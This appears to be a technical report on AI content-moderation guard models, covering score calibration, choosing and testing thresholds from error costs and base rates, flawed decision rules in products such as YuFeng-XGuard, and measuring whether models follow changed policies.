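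The strict rules allow only benign texts. The moderate rules also allow the low tier, and the loose rules allow the low and moderate tiers. For older guard models, Ding and colleagues computed $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ and picked a separate threshold for each set of rules, using a validation set of 400 texts. They tested FlexGuard with the fixed thresholds of 20, 40 and 60, and with "calibrated" thresholds tuned on the validation set.

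The table shows F1 in percent on prompts. The last row is a calculation, explained below.

| Method | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, calibrated thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| FlexGuard, fixed thresholds | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, tuned thresholds | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| WildGuard, tuned thresholds | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| Llama Guard 3, tuned thresholds | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
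| Flagging every text | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

With calibrated thresholds, FlexGuard leads Qwen3Guard by 1 point under the strict rules, 8 under the moderate rules and 11 under the loose ones. We would expect this pattern if Qwen3Guard's score measures confidence. Strict rules only require a model to detect whether a text is harmful at all, while loose rules require it to separate moderate harm from serious harm, a distinction that Qwen3Guard's training labels don't make.

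The table is a better guide to the results than the paper's prose. Qwen3Guard's F1 is reported as dropping by 19.2% from strict to loose, but that is a relative drop, equal to 16 points in absolute terms. FlexGuard's lead over GPT-5 on answers is reported as 9.64%, but in the table FlexGuard averages 80.3% and GPT-5 averages 77.4%, a relative lead of less than 4%.

### How far to trust the comparison

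Part of the drop from strict to loose comes from arithmetic. Violations make up 50% of the texts under the strict rules, 37.5% under the moderate rules and 25% under the loose rules. If a model flags everything, its recall is 1 and its precision equals the share of violations, $\pi$, so:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

This gives 66.7%, 54.5% and 40.0%. A good model's F1 also falls as violations become rarer. If a model always caught 80% of violations and wrongly flagged 10% of permitted texts, its F1 would be 84% under the strict rules, 81% under the moderate rules and 76% under the loose ones. FlexGuard's 6-point drop is about what this effect alone would produce. Qwen3Guard's 16-point drop is about twice the 8-point fall in this example, so it does seem to perform worse under looser rules, but by less than the full 16 points.

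The formula also points to a problem with some of the baselines. Llama Guard 3 scores exactly 66.67% under the strict rules on both prompts and answers. On answers, WildGuard scores 66.67% under the strict rules and 54.55% under the moderate ones. The most likely explanation for most of these scores is that tuning set the threshold so low that the model flagged every text.

WildGuard's score on answers under the moderate rules clearly reflects a failure of the tuning. It scores 54.5% with the tuned threshold, but an appendix reports 77.5% with its ordinary verdicts. Tuning should not have made it 23 points worse, because a threshold of 0.5 was presumably among the options. Qwen3Guard also does slightly better on answers without tuning, averaging 77.8% over the three sets of rules in its loose mode, compared with 76.6% after tuning. This cuts FlexGuard's average lead on answers to 2.5 points.

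The general-purpose models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao-1.8, had a different problem. Ding and colleagues gave them written rules instead of thresholds. In the prompts that the paper prints, the strict and moderate rules for judging user prompts have the same wording, and so do the moderate and loose rules for judging answers. A model given these prompts couldn't tell those levels of strictness apart, so the results are weak evidence of how well a general-purpose model would follow a clearly written change in strictness.

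FlexGuard also had an advantage in learning the benchmark's standard. Ding and colleagues used the same rubric prompts to propose FlexBench's labels and to score FlexGuard's training data. The proposed labels matched human judgments on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of answers. The paper gives identical figures for Doubao-1.6-Pro's raw scores, which suggests that the same judge proposed the labels and scored the training data. Human annotators corrected the benchmark, but people who start from a proposed label may accept some borderline labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The older guard models never trained on the rubric and had only 400 validation texts for picking a threshold.

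Agreement of 63–70% also limits what a model can learn from the training scores. Many of the judge's errors are probably small, because its scores follow the human ordering of tiers fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.83 on prompts and 0.81 on answers (1 would be a perfect match). People find severity hard to judge too. Three annotators labeled each of 200 answers for BingoGuard and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.53 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

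The results give fair evidence that a score trained on severity handles looser rules for prompts better than a confidence score. The size of the advantage is uncertain, and it may be small for answers. Training on severity doesn't seem to reduce FlexGuard's ordinary accuracy. Its average F1 on five public prompt benchmarks is 84.0%, the same as Qwen3Guard's in loose mode.

FlexBench changes only how much harm the rules allow, so these results don't cover redefined categories such as the pharmacy's narrower rule on medicines.

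### Whether Qwen3Guard has a usable score

Ding and colleagues apply a continuous threshold to Qwen3Guard, although Wang and Li say the model can't support one. Wang and Li's objection holds for the first token of the output, but the verdict word comes soon after, and software can read the logits at that position.

The resulting score is informative. On FlexBench prompts, tuned thresholds gave Qwen3Guard a higher F1 than either of its built-in modes under all three sets of rules. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared how well the scores of 13 guard models ranked unsafe texts above safe ones, across all possible thresholds. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best average, at 94.1 out of 100. Its ranking score on ToxicChat was 89.8, but its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was only 68.9%. An adjustable threshold helps in cases like this, where the model ranks texts well but the threshold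 is in the wrong place.

An operator has to decide how to count Qwen3Guard's third label, "controversial". Ding and colleagues' printed formula includes only "safe" and "unsafe". If the model gives "controversial" a probability of 0.8 and each of the others 0.1, the formula returns 0.50 and ignores the most probable label. Adding the probability of "controversial" to that of "unsafe" would give 0.90, which suits strict rules, and adding it to "safe" would give 0.10.

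### How well calibrated guard models are

A confidence score can still be useful for its proper purpose, such as deciding which verdicts a person should check. For this it needs to be calibrated. Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting a model's predictions into groups with similar confidence, then comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

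$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and 85% of them are right, while the other 400 have an average confidence of 0.75 and 70% of them are right. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 sets of prompts and answers. Even the lowest average expected calibration errors (ECE) were high, at 14.4% for WildGuard on prompts and 11.4% for MD-Judge on answers. Several models made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence. Calibration was worse on prompts written to get past safety measures, and WildGuard's confidence was unreliable even where it classified them well. On one set of these prompts, its F1 was 92.8%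 but its ECE was 34.9%.

Newer models have not solved this. The figures below, from Lek and colleagues, are ECE in percent across seven datasets:

| Model | Average | Best dataset | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8 | 1.9 | 16.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 26.6 |
| WildGuard | 10.9 | 2.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 13.8 | 3.2 | 26.9 |

LLaDA-Guard, Lek and colleagues' own model, hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the label "safe" and then assuming "unsafe". Its score comes from the difference between the two, rather than from predicting a label from the text. Because the evidence comes from many words, a single alarming phrase is less able to push the score to an extreme.

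The spread between datasets matters more to an operator than the averages, because a score of 0.9 can be trustworthy on one kind of text and badly overconfident on another. Some of the spread comes from policy, since a model can look overconfident because the people who labeled the test applied more lenient rules. Qwen3Guard's worst result is on OpenAI's moderation dataset, and Lek and colleagues ran the model in strict mode, which does much worse than loose mode against that dataset's labels.

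Written reasoning can make a guard model's confidence score almost useless. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a 3-billion-parameter guard model that reasons before its verdict and found 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, probably because the reasoning settles the verdict before the model outputs it. When the threshold was set to limit false alarms to 1% of harmless texts, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that reasoning can improve accuracy but reduce recall when false alarms are strictly limited.

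ResponseGuard, a model from the same 2026 paper, labels texts without reasoning and had an ECE of 4.3%. Excluding the half of the texts on which its confidence was lowest reduced its error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%. An operator who wants to send uncertain cases to human reviewers may therefore do better with a model that doesn't reason before giving a label.

The simplest fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the gap between the logits by a constant $T$ chosen on labeled examples. It reduced ResponseGuard's ECE to 1.5%. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked best for answers. For prompts, contextual calibration worked better. It corrects a model's built-in bias towards one label and doesn't need a labeled validation set.

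*UniGuard* (2026) describes a fix applied during training. The model is trained on the same case in several formats, and its confidence in each is pulled towards the average probability it gives the correct label across the other formats. The penalty is larger for overconfidence than for underconfidence, on the grounds that a person can review an uncertain case. An operator with no reviewers might prefer a different balance, but training has already fixed this one in the weights.

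Temperature scaling can't turn confidence into severity, because it never changes the order of the scores. With $T = 2$, the insult's score falls from 0.99 to 0.91 and the weapons question's from 0.55 to about 0.53, so raising the threshold still releases the weapons question first. FlexGuard's score measures severity and can't be read as confidence. Ding and colleagues call it "calibrated", by which they mean that they adjusted it to fit the source labels. A score of 80 means severe harm under the rubric, not that 80% of such texts are violations.

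Calibration also holds only for the policy behind the labels. Suppose 160 of 200 texts with a confidence of 0.8 are violations, so the score is well calibrated. If the operator then adds an exception that permits 60 of those 160, only half of the 200 are still violations. A model that reads the new rule should lower its scores for the permitted texts, but a model with fixed labels will keep returning 0.8. In either case, the operator has to label some texts under the new rule to find out what share of those scored 0.8 are now violations.

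## Setting thresholds and the actions they trigger

Once an operator knows what a score measures, it still has to decide what the software should do at each score. A threshold of 0.5 may look neutral because it is the middle of the scale, but it still fixes how many harmful texts get through and how many harmless ones the product stops. An operator can choose more deliberately in six steps, and should repeat steps 3 to 6 whenever a rule changes:

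1. List the actions the product can take.
2. Put a price on each kind of mistake.
3. Label examples under the new rule.
4. Sweep the thresholds, counting misses and false alarms at each one.
5. Choose the threshold with the lowest total cost.
6. Write down the choice and the reasons for it.

### Actions between allowing and blocking

Besides allowing or blocking a text, the software can add a warning, substitute a safer answer or send the text to a person. ROOST also lists muting and banning users as common actions, and OpenAI's *Moderation* guide suggests intervening with accounts that submit flagged content. The software has more options if a guard model screens an answer while the main model is still writing it. *ProbGuard*, for example, estimates the probability that an unfinished answer will turn out unsafe, so the software can continue, stop, redirect or regenerate it.

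The right action depends on what blocking would remove. In the medical-advice example, replacing the stroke answer with a safer one that keeps the advice to call an ambulance is better than blocking it.

Some products tie the action to the category. Wang and Li's instructions for OpenGuardrails sort its categories into three risk levels. Content in high-risk categories gets a preset reply, content in medium-risk ones gets a reply drawn from the operator's own knowledge base, and content in low-risk ones passes as normal. Professional medical advice, threats and hate are in the low-risk group. With those settings, an operator that lowered the threshold for medical advice would detect more of it but wouldn't block any more than before.

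Moderation API's *Thresholds*, a vendor's documentation page, describes a threshold for each policy that determines what counts as flagged, and a separate layer that determines what happens to flagged content when no more specific rule applies. An operator can therefore switch from blocking to human review without changing which texts are flagged.

### Pricing the mistakes

The price of a mistake doesn't have to be in money. It is enough to say how many false alarms would be as bad as one miss. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of blocking a permitted text, $C_{FN}$ the cost of allowing a violation, and $p$ the probability that the text is a violation. Allowing the text has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$, and blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Blocking is at least as good when

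$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} \le p\,C_{FN}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If the general chatbot's operator considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is $1/(1+9) = 0.1$. The homework tutor's operator might consider a miss 19 times as bad, which gives a threshold of 0.05. If an operator considers the two errors equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

The Alibaba team used thresholds of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for answers in its experiments, in every category. *YuFeng-XGuard* doesn't explain the choice. If the scores were calibrated, a threshold of 0.8 would mean that wrongly blocking an answer is four times as bad as letting a harmful one reach the user, and few operators would accept that ratio for dangerous weapons. The team may have found that these numbers worked well on its benchmarks, and an operator has no reason to copy them.

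Human review adds a second threshold. Suppose a review costs $R$, the reviewer is always right and the text can be held until the review is done. Review then has a lower expected cost than allowing when $p > R/C_{FN}$, and a lower expected cost than blocking when $p < 1 - R/C_{FP}$. With $C_{FP} = 1$, $C_{FN} = 9$ and $R = 0.3$, the software should allow texts with $p$ below about 0.03, block those with $p$ above 0.7 and send the rest to a person. A live chat usually can't wait for a reviewer, so its operator might show a safer answer immediately and use the review to check the rule.

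These formulas need a calibrated probability, so they don't apply to a severity score such as FlexGuard's. Most confidence scores are also too unreliable to use in them directly. Lek and colleagues found average calibration errors about as large as a threshold of 0.1. The cost ratio is still useful, but the operator has to find the matching score by testing thresholds on labeled examples.

### Sweeping thresholds when violations are rare

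Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 (1%) break the rules. The table shows invented results for one category at a range of thresholds. The last two columns give weighted totals of the mistakes. Both count each false alarm as 1, but one counts each miss as 9 and the other as 20.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Cost, miss = 9 | Cost, miss = 20 |
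|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | 5% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% | 5,400 | 5,950 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 2% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% | 2,880 | 3,980 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 0.5% | 750 | 495 | 60% | 2,745 | 5,495 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 99 | 83% | 4,599 | 10,099 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the guard model wrongly flags only 2% of permitted messages, but more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong because there are 99 permitted messages for every violation. On a benchmark where half of the texts are violations, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 98%. An operator that relied on the benchmark figure would get far more complaints than it expected.

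Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 catches 150 more violations and wrongly flags 1,485 more messages, or 9.9 false alarms for each extra violation caught. The lower threshold is therefore better if the operator considers a miss worse than 9.9 false alarms, and 0.7 is better if it doesn't. If the operator considers a miss about 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the two thresholds are almost equally good, so the exact ratio matters little. If it considers a miss 20 times as bad, 0.5 is clearly better.

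F1 does not account for how harmful the operator considers misses and false positives. It is 0.46 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.67 at 0.7, so an operator who maximized F1 would choose 0.7 however harmful the misses were.

Narrowing a rule makes violations rarer, which lowers precision even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. If the pharmacy narrows its Medicine category so that violations fall from 1% to 0.2% of messages, precision at the 0.7 threshold falls from 60% to 23%.

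### Why the best threshold can be far from the cost formula

The cost formula gave a threshold of 0.1 for a cost ratio of 9 to 1, but the threshold with the lowest cost in the table was 0.7. A gap this large can occur when the model's training data contained a far higher share of violations than real traffic does.

If half of the training examples were violations, a score of 0.30 means that about 30% of similar texts would be violations in a collection with the same mix. To translate the score, the operator changes the mix and leaves everything else alone. With $\pi$ as the share of violations in training and $\pi'$ as the share in traffic, the corrected probability is:

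$$p' = \frac{p\,\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi}}{p\,\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi} + (1-p)\,\dfrac{1-\pi'}{1-\pi}}$$

For a score of 0.30, a training share of 50% and a traffic share of 1%, this gives

$$p' = \frac{0.30 \times 0.02}{0.30 \times 0.02 + 0.70 \times 1.98} \approx 0.004$$

The text has about a 0.4% chance of being a violation. A corrected probability of 0.1 requires an original score of about 0.92, so an operator who entered 0.1 in the settings table because the cost formula recommended it would block many harmless messages.

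The correction assumes that permitted texts in training resemble those in traffic, and that violations do too. This is often wrong because safety datasets contain many harmless texts chosen to look dangerous, while much ordinary traffic is about recipes and spreadsheets. If a smaller share of harmless messages reaches a score of 0.30 in traffic than in training, the true probability of a violation at that score is higher than 0.4%. The correction can catch a threshold that is wildly wrong, but the final number should come from labeled traffic.

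### How many labeled examples a rare category needs

After a rule change, an operator can often keep most of its old labels. If the pharmacy narrows its Medicine category, people need to recheck only the texts previously labeled as Medicine violations. If it widens the category, they need to recheck permitted texts on medical subjects.

The number of violations in the labeled set matters more than its total size. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for the guard model's true recall if the model catches 90% of the labeled violations. The last column shows roughly how many randomly chosen messages people would have to read to find that many violations if 1% of traffic breaks the rule.

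| Violations labeled | Caught | Plausible recall | Messages to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 | 74–97% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 90 | 83–94% | 10,000 |
| 400 | 360 | 87–93% | 40,000 |

A test with 30 violations is enough to detect very poor recall, but not to distinguish good recall from mediocre recall. If a model catches all $n$ violations in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, which is 10% for 30 violations. For a category that makes up 0.1% of traffic, people would have to read ten times as many messages as the table shows.

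Moderation API says most teams start with its default thresholds, watch a few hundred items go through and then adjust. A sample that size is enough to notice if there are many false alarms. But if 1% of messages are violations, 300 messages would contain only about three, so the team would learn almost nothing about the violations it was missing.

Reading only flagged messages takes less work and measures precision well. In the sweep above, a threshold of 0.5 flags 2,880 messages, and a random 300 of them would include about 94 violations. Recall is much harder to measure, because the 100 missed violations are spread among 97,120 unflagged messages. A random 1,000 of those would contain one violation on average. More than a third of the time, reviewers would find none, and the operator might conclude that recall was perfect. If they found three, scaling up from the sample would give an estimated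 recall of 76%.

Operators can find missed violations more efficiently by reviewing a larger share of the messages just below the threshold. In the example, the 3,020 messages scoring between 0.3 and 0.5 are 3% of the unflagged traffic but contain half of the missed violations. Reading 1,000 of them would turn up about 17 violations. The operator can read a smaller share of the lower-scoring messages and weight each group by its real size when estimating recall. User reports and searches with a second model can uncover other misses, although they favor violations that people or the second model can detect easily.

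People can also write examples of a rare violation, and for a new danger this may be the only option. The operator can use written examples to find whole types of attack that a guard model misses, but shouldn't use them to estimate precision, because they don't reflect how often those attacks occur.

About 100 labeled violations is a reasonable minimum for giving a category its own threshold. For all 28 of YuFeng-XGuard's default categories, that would mean 2,800 labeled violations, which is more than most small companies will collect. They could use one threshold for similar categories, such as the four on cybersecurity, and set a separate one only where they have enough examples or where a miss would be clearly more or less harmful. Until a serious but rare category has enough examples, sending every text above a low score to human review is safer than guessing at a blocking threshold.

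### YuFeng-XGuard's per-category rule

Because YuFeng-XGuard's published decision rule checks only the most probable category, it can make an operator's threshold for any other category useless.

Suppose the model assigns an answer probabilities of 0.48 for "safe", 0.42 for Medicine, 0.06 for Drug Crimes and 0.04 for other harms. Because "safe" has the highest probability, the software never checks the threshold for Medicine. The answer would pass even if the operator lowered that threshold to 0.01.

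This rule affects many cautious settings. When the model is choosing mainly between "safe" and one kind of harm, the harm can rank first only if its probability is above about 0.5, so every threshold below that has the same effect. The homework tutor's "Block at 0.3" would block almost exactly what "Block at 0.5" does, and the operator wouldn't see that the stricter setting wasn't working. The rule also makes the 0.1 threshold from the cost formula practically unusable.

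The printed formula has a smaller fault. It marks a text unsafe whenever the top category reaches its threshold, even when that category is "safe". A programmer who copied the formula and gave every category a threshold of 0.5 would block texts that the model confidently labeled safe.

An operator can replace the rule in at least three ways. The table shows each one applied to the example above, with a miss counted as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

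| Decision rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Published rule | "Safe" has the highest probability | Allow |
| Compare every harm category with its own threshold | Medicine: 0.42 ≥ 0.3 | Block |
| Add up the harm categories and use one threshold | 0.42 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.52 ≥ 0.5 | Block |
| Compare expected costs | Allowing: 0.52 × 9 = 4.68. Blocking: 0.48 × 1 = 0.48 | Block |

The simplest fix is to compare each category's score with its own threshold, which makes the numbers in the settings table mean what an operator would expect. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for OpenAI's moderation service does something similar, rejecting a text if any category's score exceeds a single threshold, according to its page *openai moderation guardrail*. Checking categories separately can still miss a text whose probability is spread thinly over several harms.

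Adding up the probabilities of the harm categories catches such texts, but it can also block texts that a narrowed rule was meant to allow. The sympathetic comment about an armed group, which the model labeled safe at 0.45 under the narrowed terrorism rule, passes under the published decision rule. A summed threshold of 0.5 would block it if more than 0.5 of the remaining 0.55 is on harm categories. The sum should leave out categories that the operator has switched off, or the pharmacy will again block ordinary questions about medicines.

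Comparing the expected loss from each action accounts for harm spread across several categories and for errors being worse in some categories than in others. However, it requires every probability to be well calibrated, and few operators could check that for 28 categories. For most operators, a sensible compromise would be to set a separate threshold for each category and use a summed score only to trigger human review.

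### What the released code returns

Operators can use any of these rules, because Alibaba's example code doesn't apply the published one. According to the model card, *YuFeng-XGuard-Reason*, the code returns the probabilities of the ten most likely first tokens, dropping any that are negligible, and leaves the decision to the operator. The eleventh most likely token can't have a probability above 1/11, or about 0.09, so the ten-token limit doesn't affect thresholds of 0.1 or higher.

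The code returns the scores in two lists, and using the wrong one can disable a new rule. `risk_score` contains only codes that the software can match to a built-in category, while `token_score` contains every code, including the single letters that operators give to new categories. In the card's example, an operator has added a category of restricted goods with the code "a", and a user asks where to buy herbicide. The example uses `token_score`, which gives "a" a probability of 0.93 and "safe" 0.04. Software that used `risk_score` would probably find only the 0.04 for "safe", with no harm category to act on.

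The same gap seems to appear in the card's other examples. Under a policy that includes the new category, the sentence "Painkillers cure all diseases" gets 0.59 for "safe", 0.15 for Medicine and 0.02 for Physical Health, which add up to 0.76. The missing 0.24 is most likely on the new category, which `risk_score` leaves out. An operator who sums the harm scores in this list would get 0.17 instead of about 0.41.

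Another example shows that a threshold may need to change when a rule does. Suppose the operator has widened Dangerous Weapons to cover any discussion of bombs, even when the main model refuses to help. A user asks how to make a bomb, and the main model refuses. Under the default policy, the guard model gives this exchange a 0.9999 probability of being "safe". Under the widened rule, it correctly changes the label to Dangerous Weapons, with a confidence of 0.68. The software would still let the refusal through at the 0.8 threshold that the Alibaba team used for answers, so the new rule would have no effect unless the operator lowered the threshold, for example to 0.5.

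This is one example, but the Alibaba team's other demonstrations of changed rules also include modest scores, such as 0.67 for the mousetrap. A model may follow a runtime rule with less confidence than a rule it learned in training. Step 3 therefore has to come after the rule is written and use scores from the exact prompt the product will send. *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails*, a vendor's guide to a different technique that compares messages with stored examples, also warns that a threshold suited to one policy "does not transfer safely to another".

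### When "high" means less blocking

Many products replace numbers with names such as "low", "medium" and "high". The names are convenient, but they can refer either to the sensitivity of the screening or to the threshold, and high sensitivity requires a low threshold.

OpenGuardrails sets its "low", "medium" and "high" threshold presets at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Wang and Li use high sensitivity to mean flagging more, but a higher threshold flags less, so the names are backward if they refer to sensitivity. If they refer to the threshold itself, they are correct but easy to misread, because the paper calls the number a "sensitivity threshold".

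The mistake could be serious. Wang told the news site Help Net Security that one of his and Li's customers offers AI counseling to young people and needs extremely high sensitivity to self-harm. If that customer chose "high" and the software applied a threshold of 0.7, a message scored at 0.6 would not be flagged. Another customer handles complaints and wants to flag only the worst insults. If it chose "low", the software would apply 0.3 and flag far more insults than the customer wants. The paper doesn't show that the running product behaves this way, so an operator should test it.

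*Security Policies*, the documentation from another vendor, KoreShield, uses the names in the expected direction, with "low" requiring higher confidence before the software flags anything. An operator that switched from one product to the other could keep the same word in its settings and reverse its policy. The safest check, which takes a minute, is to send a few borderline texts at each setting and count the flags, then record the numeric threshold behind the name.

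### Building the decision in Coop

In Coop, ROOST's open-source moderation software, a rule compares a signal, such as a keyword match or a guard model's score, with a value. Zentropi's model, for example, gives scores from 0 (confidently safe) to 1 (confidently violating), with 0.5 meaning uncertain. ROOST suggests a threshold of 0.8, written as "score > 0.8", for acting only on high-confidence violations.

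A rule also specifies the type of content it covers and the action to take. When content meets the rule's conditions, Coop sends a request to the operator's server, which carries out the action. Coop treats each category from OpenAI's moderation service as a separate signal, according to ROOST's *OpenAI Moderation API*, so each category can have its own threshold.

Operators can combine conditions with AND or OR. They need to do this carefully when they want different actions at different scores, because every enforcement rule that matches takes effect, as ROOST's *Automated Routing & Enforcement* explains. Suppose one rule sends medical advice to review above 0.5 and another blocks it above 0.8. A text scored at 0.9 matches both, so Coop blocks it and also adds it to the reviewers' queue. To keep the two actions apart, the review rule needs an upper limit:

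```
Rule 1   IF medical_advice > 0.8
         THEN block

Rule 2   IF medical_advice > 0.5 AND medical_advice <= 0.8
         THEN send to manual review
```

It also matters whether a score equal to the threshold triggers the action. "Greater than 0.8" excludes a score of exactly 0.8, while YuFeng-XGuard and OpenGuardrails both act at or above the threshold. This makes little difference when scores have many decimal places, but could affect many texts if scores are whole numbers or rounded.

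Signals can also use different scales. ROOST's sample plug-in returns a random score from 0 to 100. An operator who set its threshold to 0.8 out of habit would flag more than 99% of texts.

Coop can't make a score more reliable than the model that produced it. ROOST's *Signals* treats a nudity score of 95% in one example as a 95% likelihood that a picture contains nudity, and suggests that a children's service might ban the user automatically. This is correct only if the score is calibrated for the service's own pictures. If nudity is much rarer on the service than in the training data, far more than one in 20 of those bans could be mistaken. Removing the picture and asking a person to review the account would be a better response to a single score.

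Coop can also add up a user's violations over time. In ROOST's example, a minor violation adds 1 to the user's strike score and a serious one adds 3. The operator might send the user to review at 5, restrict posting at 10 and ban the account at 20. This is fairer than banning someone for one message, but false alarms also accumulate. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, a harmless user who sends 500 messages within Coop's counting period would collect about 10 false flags. If each flag led to an action worth one strike, that user's posting would be restricted. At a rate of 0.5%, the same user would have two or three strikes.

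ROOST suggests using a chart of users' strike scores to set these limits. It says that if most users score 0 to 2 and a few score 8 or more, a limit of 8 will catch the worst offenders but not average users. The chart shows how many people a limit would affect, but not why their scores are high. A high-scoring user may be a persistent offender, someone who writes a great deal, or someone whose harmless subject the guard model often flags. The operator has to read some of these users' messages to find out which.

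### Recording the choice

According to ROOST's *Rules*, Coop shows the result of every condition in the rule for each matching item in a sample. These results explain why a text was blocked at a threshold of 0.8, but not why the operator chose that threshold. For that, the operator needs a separate note with the rule text, the weight given to each kind of mistake, the labeled examples, the assumed share of violations and the results of the threshold sweep.

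For the category in the sweep above, the operator might write in the note that it chose 0.7 because it considered a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, and that 0.5 would be better if the ratio rose above 9.9. Anyone who later disagrees can argue about the ratio, which is a policy question, without repeating the measurements.

The note should also name the exact version of the guard model. Mozilla.ai's wrapper uses OpenAI's latest moderation model by default, but the operator can specify a dated version instead. With the default, OpenAI could change the model and shift its scores while the threshold stayed at 0.7.

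## Testing whether a changed rule is obeyed

After editing a rule and choosing a threshold, an operator needs to check whether the guard model's verdicts follow the new text. Published scores help little because most benchmarks apply a single policy, usually one close to the standard the model learned in training. A model can therefore score well without using the rules in its prompt.

In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, three of them built for safety classification. Each model labeled prompts as safe or unsafe, with and without a written definition of "unsafe". Average accuracy differed by no more than about two percentage points between the two conditions.

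They then changed the definition. One version permitted any mention of self-harm and prohibited any mention of sexual content. Another prohibited every mention of a listed subject, so even a request for self-harm support services counted as unsafe. On a set of prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but on average about 5% did.

Most of the models could follow a strange rule unrelated to safety. When the definition said that only ball sports were unsafe, most of them labeled every test text correctly. But Anthropic's Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya mislabeled 15–45% of the texts that were harmful but didn't mention sport, and two of the dedicated safety models, Llama Guard and Nemotron, also did poorly. Models seem to struggle when a new rule contradicts what training taught them about harm.

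Alloula and colleagues improved results by replacing the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removing every mention of safety from the instructions, which more than doubled the share of verdicts that changed. An operator can try this with a model that accepts any output format, but not with YuFeng-XGuard, whose category codes are fixed.

They also found no consistent relationship between a model's steerability and its accuracy, so an operator can't use one to predict the other. Some vendors now publish steerability scores. Zentropi reports 0.766 for CoPE-B-S1 on its own steerability benchmark, up from 0.634 for its previous text model. The improvement is probably real, but an operator can't tell from a single score on the vendor's benchmark whether the model will follow a particular edit.

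### Two rates to measure

Overall accuracy can hide a complete failure to follow a rule change. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation test with 50,000 posts, 10,000 of which get a different label when the policy changes. A model that kept applying the old policy perfectly would still label 80% of the posts correctly.

It is more useful to split the texts by whether their correct label changes:

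- **Follow rate:** of the texts whose label should change, the share that the model judges correctly under both the old rule and the new one.
- **Spillover rate:** of the texts whose label should stay the same, the share whose verdict changes anyway.

A model that ignored the new policy would have a follow rate of 0. The simplest measures of steerability count every changed verdict as a success, including changes in the wrong direction.

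### Adding, widening and narrowing a rule

The Alibaba team built two tests of changed rules for *YuFeng-XGuard*. One adds rules for an online shop, such as a ban on goods that infringe intellectual property, and the other widens or narrows existing categories.

| Model | Added rules: recall | Precision | F1 | Changed scope: recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
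| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

The models make opposite mistakes on the two tests. When rules are added, almost everything they flag is a violation, but they miss some violations (36% for gpt-oss-safeguard). When the scope of the rules changes, they catch nearly all violations but also flag many permitted texts.

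A model that follows widened rules but ignores narrowed ones should have high recall and precision near 0.5. Suppose a test has 100 texts that a widened rule newly prohibits and 100 that a narrowed rule newly permits. If the model flags 95 of the first 100 and 88 of the others, its recall is 0.95 and its precision is 95/183, or 0.52, the same scores as gpt-oss-safeguard. An operator that narrowed a rule to stop false alarms would still get nearly all of them.

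This is only one possible explanation. To interpret the precision, one also needs the class balance, the share $\pi$ of test texts that are violations. With recall $R$ and precision $P$, the share of permitted texts that the model wrongly flags is

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = R \times \frac{1-P}{P} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The same published scores can therefore describe a tolerable model or a nearly useless one:

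| Violations in the test | gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flags | YuFeng-XGuard wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 12% |
| 33% | 44% | 24% |
| 50% | 88% | 48% |

The other results suggest that the real share of violations is near 50%. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B caught 4% of the violations and Qwen3-32B caught 95%, yet both had a precision of 0.50. A model that flags texts at random has a precision equal to the share of violations, however often it flags, so the simplest explanation is that about half the texts were violations and both models were close to guessing.

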